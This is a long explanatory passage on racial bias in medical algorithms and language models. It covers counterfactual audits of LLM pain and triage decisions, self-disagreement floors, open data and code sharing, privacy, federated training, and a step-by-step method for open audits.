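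A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, so it tends to repeat ideas that were common in that text, including some that medicine has since dropped. Papers and web pages from 2009 to 2021 explain the race multiplier in kidney function estimates, and many of them are still online alongside the pages that replaced them. The wording of a question can affect which version a user gets, and so can chance, because the model normally picks each word partly at random.

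An answer based on the old equation would keep the Black man in the earlier kidney example off the transplant list, while one based on the new equation would let him join.

Medical text also reflects the habits of the doctors who wrote it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews the evidence on pain. US studies have repeatedly found that Black patients and other minorities get less pain treatment than White patients. In one study, half of the White medical trainees surveyed believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. A 2021 test called Q-Pain found that the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended pain treatment differently depending on the patient's race and gender. Neither had the training on human feedback that discourages such answers in later models, which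 suggests that a model can learn the disparity from text alone.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four commercial models nine questions, five times each. Every model gave some answers based on debunked ideas about race, and answers to the same question varied. According to *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, the topics that drew race-based answers included kidney function, lung capacity and skin thickness. The researchers chose questions likely to expose such errors, so the study shows that the models still reproduced these ideas, but not how often ordinary users would encounter them.

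In 2024, Travis Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 in two ways. First, they asked it to invent typical patients with a disease and compared the patients' races with real US figures. GPT-4 produced stereotyped patients. Second, they gave it real cases, changed only the patient's race, and compared the ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Xing and Gouliev (2025) describe and repeat both tests in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*.

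Xing and Gouliev ran both tests on five newer models. In the first, each model invented 100 patients for each of ten diseases. The models were instructed to follow the real figures, but the racial mix was significantly wrong for every model and every disease. One likely reason is that a model writing one patient at a time tends to choose the most typical patient. If 60% of people with a disease were Black, such a model could make nearly all 100 patients Black. This matters most in teaching, where students might learn not to suspect the disease in patients of other races.

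The second test used ten emergency cases. The rank that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 gave the most important diagnoses did not differ significantly by race, but there were eight significant differences for Grok 3, four for Llama 3.3 and two for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can therefore misrepresent who gets a disease and still diagnose individual patients consistently across races.

### The counterfactual audit

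Zack's second test is an example of a counterfactual audit, which submits the same case several times and changes only the patient's stated or implied identity. It usually works like this:

1. The researchers write a case, or take one from hospital records, and remove the patient's identity.
2. They make copies that differ only in a label such as "Black woman" or "White man", or in a name that suggests one. One copy may have no label, as a control.
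3. They give every copy to the model with the same question, usually several times.
4. For each case, they subtract the answer for a reference patient from the answer for each of the others.
5. They average the differences over all the cases and test whether chance could explain them. A 5% threshold lets through about one false alarm in 20 tests, so an audit with many comparisons needs a stricter one.

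The method comes from hiring research. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that, among applicants with identical CVs, employers called back those with White-sounding names more often than those with Black-sounding names. Mullainathan was later one of the researchers on the care-management study.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues used the method to test nine language models, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). They gave the models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The backgrounds covered characteristics such as race, income, housing and sexual orientation.

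Language models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the same cases without labels, and more often than the doctors' baseline, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). The main differences remained after correction for the number of comparisons. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the cases warranted. They also recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled high-income.

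Careful prompting reduced bias in only 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the audit with 500 cases and found that the newer GPT-5's decisions varied with the patient's label at least as much as GPT-4o's.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

If a model recommends a scan for the White version of a case but not for the Black version, race may be the reason, or the model might have changed its answer even if researchers had submitted the White version twice. The instability floor is how often a model changes its answer when the case stays the same.

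In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's decisions change when the same case is repeated. They ran 16 invented cases through a simulated hospital visit ten times each, using a model listed as Claude Haiku 4.5, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per visit, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid. Each case's ten runs form 45 pairs, which gave 4,320 comparisons of decisions that should have matched. The decisions differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

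The floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the instructions gave no criteria. It ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, so an auditor cannot use a figure measured on another system. The instability was concentrated in a few difficult decisions, and all ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

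The researchers also worked out how the floor relates to the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes with the patient's identity. Suppose a model says yes to one version of a case with probability p. Two runs disagree if one says yes and the other says no, so

floor = 2p(1 − p).

If the probability for another version of the patient is q, the expected flip rate is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which rearranges to

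expected flips = average of the two floors + (q − p)².

Suppose that a model recommends a scan for the White version of a case 50% of the time and for the Black version 60% of the time. The floors, which are the rates at which two answers to the same version differ by chance, are 0.50 and 0.48, with an average of 0.49. The expected flip rate between versions is this average plus the square of the change in probability, or 0.49 + 0.1² = 0.50. This equals the floor for the White version, so an auditor who compared those two numbers would see no effect, although the model recommends ten more scans per 100 Black patients than per 100 White patients.

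| Chance of a scan, White version → Black version | Floor, White version | Expected flips | Only the Black version gets a scan | Only the White version gets a scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% → 60% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 60% → 70% | 48% | 46% | 28% | 18% |

In the last row, the flip rate is below the floor even though there is a real effect, because the model's answers become more consistent as the probability moves away from 50%. Even compared with the correct average floor, a ten-point change in probability adds only one point to the flip rate, which an audit could easily miss.

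The last two columns show the direction of the flips, which the flip count leaves out. If identity has no effect, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so an excess in one direction is evidence of an effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend a paired test that uses the direction of each flip. This test can still miss an effect if a label raises the chance of a scan in some cases and lowers it in others, because the two changes can cancel out.

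An audit should use the same settings as the hospital, because changing them to reduce randomness creates a different system from the one that gives a single ordinary answer. Always choosing the most likely word eliminated disagreement between repeated runs in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model on a commercial server still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority answer of five runs reduced the main model's baseline disagreement with itself by 39%.

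The Mount Sinai team checked repeatability by running 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. That check compared overall rates, so a model could pass it while recommending scans for a different 30 of the 100 patients each time.

### Pain treatment in 17 models

In November 2026 Young and Matthews ran one of the most careful audits so far. They asked models to rate a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decide on opioid treatment. Each case came in eight versions, covering four races and two sexes, and they compared the other seven with the version with a White man. Some runs stated the patient's race, while others gave only a name, such as Lakisha Washington or Greg Baker.

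In a pilot, when the case included the patient's own rating, such as 9 out of 10, the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. Bias could not appear in a copied number, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behavior.

The first study covered four models and six cases. The second covered 17 models, some with more than one group of settings, for a total of 24 configurations. It also added 50 cases that a doctor had written for Q-Pain. None of its 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the Q-Pain cases, the study ruled out pain-rating differences of more than about a quarter of a point.

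The evidence on opioids is weaker. The first study could not rule out gaps of 20 percentage points, and the second, even with the 50 Q-Pain cases, could rule out only gaps larger than about 16 points. The Q-Pain cases were also easy in one respect, because the reference answer was always to offer a low dose of the opioid. In 9 of the 17 configurations that answered them, the model offered the drug to the White man at least 95% of the time. If a model offers the drug to almost every patient, there is little room for differences between patients to appear.

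The finding of no significant differences in 1,386 comparisons also depends on how many comparisons the researchers corrected for. Nearly half of the comparisons (672) came from the first study, which had only six cases, too few for any difference to pass a corrected test. When the researchers corrected only for the seven comparisons within each model and outcome, six differences in pain ratings and opioid offers remained significant. All six favoured Black patients and appeared when the text stated the patient's race. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men, which would matter to patients if confirmed.

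One model, Gemma 3, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but nearly all of that gap came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. If the researchers had used only one name per group, they might have reported the effect of that name as a bias against White men.

The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's identity did. The share of White male patients who got the high dose ranged from 6% in one configuration to 93% in another. Running the same version of Gemma 3 on a different service, at a different numerical precision, raised the high-dose share by about 25 percentage points. The commercial models were fairly old or small, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

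### Teams of models in emergency triage

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before answering, hoping the group will correct individual errors. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether discussion also removes bias by asking models to assign 120 real emergency cases a triage level from 1, the most urgent, to 5.

Each team had five copies of the same model. The copies first answered independently, then revised their answers over two rounds, and a final step combined the results. The researchers tried five models and four arrangements, which differed in which copies could read each other's answers. They ran each of the 20 combinations three times, making 60 runs.

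The teams rated the Black version of the cases as more urgent on average in 57 runs and as equally urgent in the other three. Across the 20 combinations, the average gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 triage levels, equivalent to moving two to eight of the 120 patients up one level. The effect is therefore consistent but small. The researchers ran no significance tests, and the 60 runs all used the same 120 cases, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent experiments.

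Before any discussion, changing the patient's race changed the triage level in 6% to 11% of the copies' answers, depending on the model. That rate alone could be noise, so it is useful to also count the direction of the changes. Llama rated the Black version as more urgent 99 times and the White version as more urgent 11 times. The ratios for the other four models ranged from about 2 to 1 to about 5 to 1. These counts include repeated answers to the same cases, so a few unusual cases could have a large influence.

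The researchers then tried to correct the bias at the final step, either by adding an instruction to be fair or by removing every mention of race from the input. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 levels, because the copies' triage numbers already contained the difference. Asking each copy to check itself for bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

In a separate run, two of the models explained their answers, and they gave the Black and White versions of a patient different triage levels in 62 of 720 comparisons. None of the 1,983 explanations mentioned race, so a hospital that reviewed them would not have found the cause.

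The researchers prefer a design in which each copy of the model sees a different version of the patient, for example one labelled White, one labelled Black and one with no race given. When all the copies could read each other's answers, the gap between copies that saw the Black version and copies that saw the White version shrank by 67% to 94%. But the copies make one joint decision for each patient, so this figure measures disagreement among them.

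A simpler fix is to remove race from the case before any copy of the model reads it. In the study, this necessarily eliminated the gap and barely changed accuracy. In real records, however, a model might still infer race from other details.

### Why the audits give different answers

| Study | How the model learned the patient's race | Decision | How the researchers judged a difference | Result for Black patients |
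|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | Stated | Urgency, tests, treatment and mental health referral | Tests with correction | More urgent care, invasive treatment and mental health evaluation |
| Young and Matthews | Stated, or suggested by a name | Pain rating, opioid offer and dose | Tests with correction | Nothing survived across the whole study; six differences within models favoured Black patients |
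| Wang and colleagues | Stated | Triage level | Direction of the gap, without tests | More urgent in 57 of 60 runs |

The three studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. When the text stated the patient's race, the average pain rating in the second study was higher for Black patients than for White patients in 15 of 17 configurations, usually by a few hundredths of a point. Counting how many differences go in the same direction, as Wang and colleagues did, would make this look like a consistent bias. Testing each triage gap separately and correcting for all the comparisons might leave few of the 20 combinations significant. Neither approach is wrong. A count of directions can pick up a small effect that many models share, but results from models trained on similar text are not independent.

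Developers train models to be careful with explicit mentions of race. Young and Matthews suggest that this training might explain why stating the patient's race produced a stronger shift towards Black patients than names did, though they did not test the idea. They also cite research using 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different and sometimes opposite conclusions about bias.

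Some tasks also leave more room for bias than others. In the Q-Pain cases, the medical facts explained 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings. Triage, by contrast, has many borderline cases, where a slight bias can change the answer. The form of the question matters too. In a study of hiring, lending and medical triage that Young and Matthews cite, asking a model to rate applicants instead of ranking them changed the results about as much as the applicants' names did.

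Details unrelated to race can also change a model's answer. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) added facts such as eye colour and a liking for chocolate to descriptions of invented psychiatric patients. These additions changed the predicted risk of hospitalisation and made it less stable. An audit for racial bias should therefore include a medically irrelevant detail as a control, to separate the effect of race from the effect of extra words.

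Race may also affect care through other parts of the record. Young and Matthews cite an emergency triage study in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history caused harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. If Black patients' notes mention these factors more often, a model could treat them worse on average and still pass an audit that changes only the race label.

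### When the difference favours Black patients

Higher urgency ratings for Black patients may seem like a welcome correction, because other tools and doctors have often underestimated their needs. The triage study offers a little evidence for this view. The models tended to rate cases as less urgent than the hospital had recorded, so giving the version of a case with a Black patient a higher urgency rating made that rating slightly more accurate for four of the five models.

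The shift is still an error, because the two versions describe the same illness. If a model underestimates urgency, it should be corrected for every patient who needs more urgent care, including the White patient with identical symptoms who now waits longer. A label also can't identify which Black patients doctors have overlooked. Unnecessary care can also cause harm. An invasive procedure can cause injury, an opioid can cause dependence, and an unjustified mental health referral may distract a doctor from a physical illness.

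Identical cases should get identical answers only if the same words and numbers mean the same thing for both patients, which is not true of pulse oximeter readings. A model that gave the same answer to the Black and White versions of a case with a reading of 95% would pass a counterfactual audit but underestimate the danger to the Black patient. Only a comparison with a blood test or with what later happened to real patients could reveal this mistake.

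## Open data, open code and patient participation

Comparing a model's answers with blood tests or with patients' later health takes data that most outsiders don't have. In their 2021 call for open science, Norori and colleagues argue that sharing more of the data, code and decisions behind medical AI would make it fairer. They trace bias to three sources:

- Data. Research participants come disproportionately from rich Western countries. For example, 81% of the studies that search the whole genome for links to disease cover people of European ancestry, so inherited-risk scores built on them may work less well for others.
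- Algorithms. A model can learn to favour the commonest group in its training data. If 80% of the images show healthy people, a model that calls every image healthy is 80% accurate and finds no disease.
- People. Developers decide which problems are worth solving, and doctors supply many of the labels. Both may have prejudices.

To catch useless models like the one in the second example, Norori and colleagues suggest the F1 score:

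F1 = TP ÷ (TP + (FP + FN)/2)

Here TP is the number of ill patients the model finds, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of ill patients it misses. A model that calls everyone healthy scores 0. But a single F1 score for all patients can hide a racial gap. Suppose a model finds 81 of 90 ill White patients and 5 of 10 ill Black patients, and raises 14 false alarms. Its F1 score is 86 ÷ (86 + 14), or 0.86, although it misses half of the ill Black patients.

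Norori and colleagues also cite the care-management algorithm, whose main fault lay in people's choice to predict cost, not in the data or the algorithm. Most of the open science proposals, however, concern data and code.

### Sharing patient records

Two widely used open collections are MIMIC, which holds records and chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, and eICU, which covers intensive care units across the United States. Both are open to any researcher who qualifies. According to *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), applicants must obtain credentials, complete training in research on human subjects and sign a data use agreement. They may not share patients' records with anyone else.

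Open data have exposed several of the faults described in earlier sections. Miller and colleagues used them to measure the SOFA score's miscalibration, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used public X-ray collections to find which patients AI models wrongly labelled healthy. Bernhardt and colleagues could then examine the same collections and show how much the mix of illnesses differed between groups. Open data also let outsiders catch simple errors. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), an audit that drew on six open chest X-ray collections, had to discard one patient's recorded age of 238.

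Open records can reveal a faulty measurement only if they also contain a better one, such as a blood test to compare with an oximeter reading. They also provide little information about commercial products. To find the effect of the cost label, Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital's private records and the scores that the product had given the hospital's patients.

Open data may also change who does the research. Charpignon, Celi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity and inclusion*, compared 2,307 papers on AI in intensive care that used the open datasets MIMIC or eICU with 2,912 that used only private data. At least one author worked in a low- or middle-income country in 10.1% of the open-data papers and 6.2% of the others. Among US-based authors, 8.6% of those using open data worked at minority-serving institutions, compared with 5.6% of those using private data. The share of women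 was no higher among authors using open data.

The difference between countries was no longer significant when the researchers assumed that none of the papers with missing affiliations had an author from a poorer country. Celi also works at the MIT laboratory that maintains MIMIC. The larger limitation is that the study counted authors but did not test whether more varied teams find or correct more bias.

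Open data often come from very few places. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, report that most health datasets cover a small number of countries. If hundreds of teams build and test their models on MIMIC, they may produce models that suit one hospital in Boston. Adding hospitals helps, but Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, cite research in which models trained on images from several hospitals often learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

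Nightingale Open Science, a data library that Mullainathan and Obermeyer helped to found, addresses biased labels by linking medical images to what later happened to the patients. Developers can then train models on outcomes instead of doctors' readings, which should remove some errors that come from doctors' judgment. But an outcome such as a later cancer diagnosis still depends on who gets tested.

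### Privacy and consent

Deleting names does not make a record anonymous. Norori and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat recordings of brain waves as anonymous, but such a recording can identify a person much as a fingerprint can.

Ordinary facts can also identify people, especially members of small groups. Suppose a hospital publishes 50,000 records with each patient's age, sex and week of admission. There are about 9,400 combinations of these facts (90 ages × 2 sexes × 52 weeks). If patients are spread evenly, about five share each combination, so someone who knows all three facts about a neighbour usually can't tell which record is theirs. But if the records also give race, and 2,000 of the patients belong to a small racial group, about four in five of those patients would be the only member of their group with their combination. Someone who knew their race and the other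 three facts could find their record.

Hospitals can reduce this risk by merging small groups into a category such as "other", but then nobody can check how well an algorithm works for each of those groups. Deleting patient identifiers also limits what researchers can check. Two of the X-ray collections in the 2026 audit have none, so researchers who divide the images themselves cannot ensure that no patient appears in both the training and test images.

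Patients often have no say in whether researchers reuse their records. The Boston hospital's review board, for example, waived individual consent for MIMIC. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 89% of patients oppose sharing their data for secondary uses. The figure comes from one source, and people's answers probably depend on who would use the data and why, but it is good reason not to assume that patients approve.

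*Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias* (Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, 2023), from a panel convened by two US health agencies, recommends telling patients when an algorithm contributes to their care and about any chance to opt out. It also recommends that algorithms respect data sovereignty, the idea that data are subject to the laws of the nation they come from, which matters especially to Indigenous nations.

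Asking patients for consent can make medical data less representative. If Black patients trust hospitals less, partly because of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, more of them may refuse to share their records, and models will be trained on data from fewer Black patients. A hospital that used their records anyway would give them another reason for distrust.

### Federated training

Norori and colleagues propose federated training as a way to use many hospitals' records without collecting them in one place. In its basic form it works like this:

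1. A central server sends every hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients.
3. The hospitals send back the model's new settings and keep the records.
4. The server averages the settings, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients.
5. The server sends out the averaged model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

If hospital k has n_k of the N patients and its training produces the settings w_k, the averaged model is

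w = Σ (n_k / N) × w_k

Federated learning, which trains a shared model without moving patient records, could include hospitals that serve many Black patients but cannot release their data. It would not correct errors in those records. In a simple example, the model is a single number that estimates how common an illness is. Hospital A has 9,000 patients and hospital B has 1,000, and 10% of the patients at each are ill. Doctors diagnose 80% of the ill patients at A and 60% at B, so the hospitals' own estimates are 8% and 6%. The federated estimate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 6% = 7.8%, the same as pooling the records would give. This is still below the true rate of 10%, and it is closer to the larger hospital's estimate than to the smaller one's.

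Federated training can also make bias harder to find, because no researcher can examine all the records. The hospitals would have to run the same audit locally and compare results by race. Norori and colleagues say federated training is promising for privacy but give no evidence that it has narrowed a racial gap.

### Common standards and dataset documentation

Hospitals are hard to compare when they record the same facts differently. The MIMIC and eICU datasets use different categories for race and ethnicity. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, the author had to merge MIMIC's narrower categories into broader ones, match eICU's to them and put patients with no documented race or ethnicity under "Unknown/Other". Another researcher might merge the categories differently and find a different racial gap.

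Norori and colleagues recommend adopting existing data standards, such as openEHR, and involving patients in their design. They also want datasets to record facts such as income, because nobody can check for bias related to a characteristic that the data leave out. Wu and colleagues add that hospitals and researchers have only partly adopted two newer standards, OMOP and MEDS. A common format would let researchers run the same audit at many hospitals. It would not correct a child's wrongly recorded race, and broad categories can hide a gap that affects only part of a group.

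Users can learn from a dataset's documentation what the data cannot show. Alderman and colleagues describe STANDING Together, an international project that produced 29 recommendations. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and a committee of 12 patients and members of the public helped set its scope. According to the project, every dataset has limitations, and failing to describe them is a further limitation.

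Laws and Cockburn (2025) explain in *Data Fit for Health Equity* that 18 of the items are for people who create datasets. These items cover where the data came from, which demographic groups they include, how they may have changed over time and what could have biased them. The other 11 are for developers, who are asked to record the choices they make with the data and to consider groups that already have worse health.

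The recommendations do not name race because the relevant categories differ between countries. That makes sense for an international guideline, but as a result a dataset's creators could overlook race where it matters.

Good documentation could show a developer that the label "low oxygen" came from an oximeter, or that untested patients were counted as healthy. It could also have shown how few of the skin images that Wen and colleagues reviewed had a recorded skin type, though it would not have added any photographs of dark skin. Laws and Cockburn report that regulators in the UK and Australia have acknowledged the recommendations, which Laws helped to write. They also say that full adoption could be expensive and that supporting tools are lacking. They offer no evidence yet that the recommendations have affected any algorithm's accuracy.

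### Artificial patients and images

Norori and colleagues suggest generating artificial images when real ones are scarce. Their example is a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so the first learns to make images that pass as real. A developer could then add generated pictures of disease on dark skin to the training data. Norori and colleagues leave the question of whether this reduces errors to future studies.

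An image generator cannot add variety that its training images lack. Wen and colleagues found a total of ten images recorded as type V skin across the 21 open collections they reviewed. If one kind of cancer makes up 5% of growths on such skin, the chance that ten photographs include none is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they include none, a generator trained on them could produce 10,000 variations without showing that cancer.

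An image generator might learn what the cancer looks like on pale skin and then darken the picture. That works only if the disease looks the same apart from the background colour, which a doctor would need real photographs to check. Artificial records have a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues warn that they often leave out rare diseases and the complicated ways health varies between groups.

Synthetic data are useful as a stand-in for records that a hospital can't release. Obermeyer and colleagues published a synthetic version of their care-management data, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used it years later to show that giving a model fewer inputs can reduce label bias. A synthetic copy is reliable only for the patterns its makers preserved.

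### The dispute over Google's breast-screening model

In January 2020 a team at Google reported in Nature that its AI system could outperform radiologists at reading mammograms in some settings. The team did not release the code, which it said depended heavily on internal tools and hardware. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues objected in the same journal that October, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020).

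They argued that a written description cannot replace code, because small details can change a model's results. The system combined three neural networks, and the paper omitted the learning rate for two of them. The learning rate controls how much a model changes at each step of training. The paper also omitted the settings for the random alterations that the team made to the training images.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues wrote that Google could have released the trained model, small artificial examples, or code that outsiders could read even if they could not run it. If the team could not share the images, it could have published the model's prediction and the correct answer for each case. Without such material, they wrote, Google's paper became "a promotion of a closed technology".

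Google's researchers replied in the same issue:

- Any researcher could apply for the largest dataset, a British collection that Google had helped to fund. The American images belonged to a hospital system, so Google could not share them.
- They published the missing settings in an addendum.
- Most of the code built on software that Google had already made public. The rest moved data around its own computers and had "scant scientific value".
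- Regulators commonly treat such a model as a medical device, so releasing it without oversight could lead to misuse. The law on liability was also unsettled.
- Companies need to earn money from medical technology to keep developing it.
- A trained model's settings might expose information about the patients in its training data.

Google was right that it could not give away a hospital's images, and in the addendum it conceded the point about missing settings. Its argument about the remaining code is weaker, because outsiders cannot judge the value of code they have never seen. The danger of misuse is a good reason to keep an unapproved model away from patients, but a weaker reason to stop researchers from running it on stored images. The privacy risk is real, and it also applies to the settings that hospitals exchange in federated training. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had already argued that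 differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit what a model can reveal about any one person, could reduce this risk.

Neither side discussed race. The critics' fallback suggestion would have been the most useful release for a racial audit. With each patient's prediction, correct answer and race, outsiders could have calculated sensitivity for each racial group without access to the mammograms or the code.

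Some developers now share part of their work. The company behind the lung screening model in *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) withheld its patented code but released the model's predictions and the code for evaluating them. Others remain closed. The code for the cancer model in *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) is proprietary, and its owners consider requests from academic researchers case by case.

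### How often researchers share code and data

In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review 3,967 papers that built or tested medical prediction models. All cited TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for such models, or its 2024 update for AI. Only 12.2% shared their code, though the rate had reached 15.8% by 2025. The update explicitly encourages code sharing, and 29.7% of the 2025 papers that cited it shared code, compared with 11.8% of those that cited the original. Differences in study type and journal may explain some of that gap.

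Much of the shared code would be hard to reuse. Of the 380 code collections that the researchers examined, 38% listed the other software needed to run the code, and 22% gave the versions. Only 4% included tests.

Reviews of single fields give similar or lower figures. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* found that code was available for 17.5% of 371 studies, including those where it was available only in part or on request. *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, a review of 153 cervical cancer studies, found that code was available for 3.9% and that 13% reported freely available data.

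Wu and colleagues estimate that 74% of health AI papers use private data or share no code. They searched about 2,600 papers for the names of well-known datasets and code-sharing sites. When they checked 30 papers by hand, half used public data, whereas their search had found a third, so the 74% estimate is probably somewhat too high. Even so, health AI lags behind AI research in general, where the share of empirical papers using open datasets rose from 68% in 2014 to 91% in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026).

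Without the code, researchers often cannot reproduce a result even when the data are open. The same study cites an attempt to reproduce published AI results that succeeded for 6 of 7 papers with open code and data, but only 5 of 15 with open data alone. In medicine, *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* describes a review of 28 studies that all used MIMIC to predict deaths. When the reviewers tried to select the same patients as each study, their group differed in size from the published one by over 25% for more than half of the studies. The studies had not described clearly enough whom they included. A racial gap measured in the published group may not appear in the reviewers' group.

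### What open weights reveal

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If developers release code without weights, outsiders have to train a new model, which may behave differently. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*, examined 113 deep-learning studies from leading radiology journals in 2022. Training code was available for 22%, but only 11.5% provided a model that others could run on new patients. By contrast, 73% of studies using traditional regression published enough for others to apply the model, often just a formula.

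Vyas and colleagues could list 13 race-adjusted tools because anyone can read a term for race in a printed formula. Nobody can find racial bias by reading the millions of weights in an image model, so outsiders have to run the model and examine its behaviour.

| What developers release | What outsiders can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A printed formula | Every input and how much it counts | Errors in the patients' records behind it |
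| Training code | How developers processed the data, and usually the label | How the finished model performs |
| Weights, with code to run them | Errors by race among the outsiders' own patients | The training data and how people labelled them |
| Predictions with outcomes and race | Calibration and sensitivity in the developers' patients | The cause of any gap |

The strongest evidence for sharing models comes from the Stanford skin study. Daneshjou and colleagues closed the performance gap between light and dark skin in the two models they could retrain, but they could only document ModelDerm's poor results because they could not alter it. Outsiders who have a model's weights can also check whether its internal features reveal a patient's race.

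*Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) collects breast screening models from several teams and lets a hospital test them all on its own images with the same measures of accuracy. The hospital still needs good images of its own, because the most popular public sets of screening mammograms were small and outdated.

An algorithm's weights do not show what its score means. If the maker of the care-management algorithm had published only the weights, outsiders could have calculated scores from insurance claims, but they would have needed data on patients' later costs and illnesses to discover that the scores tracked cost. The company could have told them this in one sentence naming the label, the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict. A law could require that disclosure without forcing the company to release its code.

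Open weights let auditors repeat a test on the same version of a language model. But they do not reveal the training text, so auditors cannot check how many pages about the old kidney formula the model learned from. The test result also may not hold for a hospital's system, because the same version of a model can answer differently on another service, as Young and Matthews found with Gemma 3.

### Patients as participants

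Norori and colleagues want patients to help design algorithms and collect the data. They cite OpenAPS, a project in which people with type 1 diabetes designed openly available technology that adjusts their insulin automatically. Several studies have used data pooled by its users. On another platform, Open Humans, people can share personal data, propose research questions and publish their own algorithms.

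Both projects show that patients can produce useful technology and data, but not that their participation reduces racial bias. Building an insulin system takes time, equipment and technical confidence, so the people who do it are unlikely to represent everyone with diabetes. A project that relies on volunteers could repeat the gaps in existing data.

Patient participation is also hard to verify. In the master's thesis *No Patient Left Behind*, San José Sánchez (2024) examined three open intensive care datasets, including eICU, and could not establish whether patients had helped to create them.

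Chin and colleagues include participation among their five principles. The others are to pursue health equity at every stage, make algorithms transparent and explainable, state fairness trade-offs openly, and hold people accountable for the results. Because published evidence was limited, the panel based the principles partly on public meetings and comments, so they reflect considered judgment more than tested methods. They apply from the choice of the problem an algorithm should solve through its monitoring and possible withdrawal. The panel also wants redress for people whom biased algorithms have harmed.

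Patient participation could help most when developers choose the label, because open data and code arrive after that choice. If patients had been asked what an extra-care programme is for, they might well have said that it should help the sickest people, and questioned a score based on cost. They could also help to set cut-offs. UTICalc's 2% threshold is a trade-off between missed infections and uncomfortable catheters, and parents have as much reason as doctors to hold a view on that.

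## How to test an algorithm for racial bias in the open

Patients can help choose a label only while developers are still designing the model. An auditor usually arrives later and first has to find out which label the developers chose, which can be hard. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for hospitals, insurers and regulators, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) imagine an auditor who asks the head of a population health team what its "risk engine" predicts and is told that it predicts risk. The auditor has to read the maker's promotional material to learn that the label is next year's costs.

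An open audit, one that outsiders can check and repeat, can follow this order:

1. State the decision that the algorithm informs and the outcome that matters for it.
2. Find out the label and compare it with that outcome.
3. Plot the average outcome by race at each score.
4. Compare who falls above the cut-off.
5. Compare the share of ill patients in each group whom the algorithm misses.
6. Train a model on a better label and repeat steps 3 to 5.
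7. Publish the method, the code and the results.
8. Repeat the audit after deployment.

### Choosing the outcome

The playbook lists tools whose label may differ from the outcome that matters. The last column gives the playbook's reasons to suspect bias, not measurements of it.

| Tool | Outcome that matters | What the tool uses instead | Why it may be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index, for triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's judgement and the resources the patient will probably use | Resource use varies with race and insurance |
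| 6-Clicks score, for planning discharge | Being able to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | Poor mobility is a bigger problem for people with little money |
| Kellgren-Lawrence grade, for knee X-rays | Severity of osteoarthritis | Severity that a radiologist can see | Radiologists miss some causes of knee pain in underserved groups |

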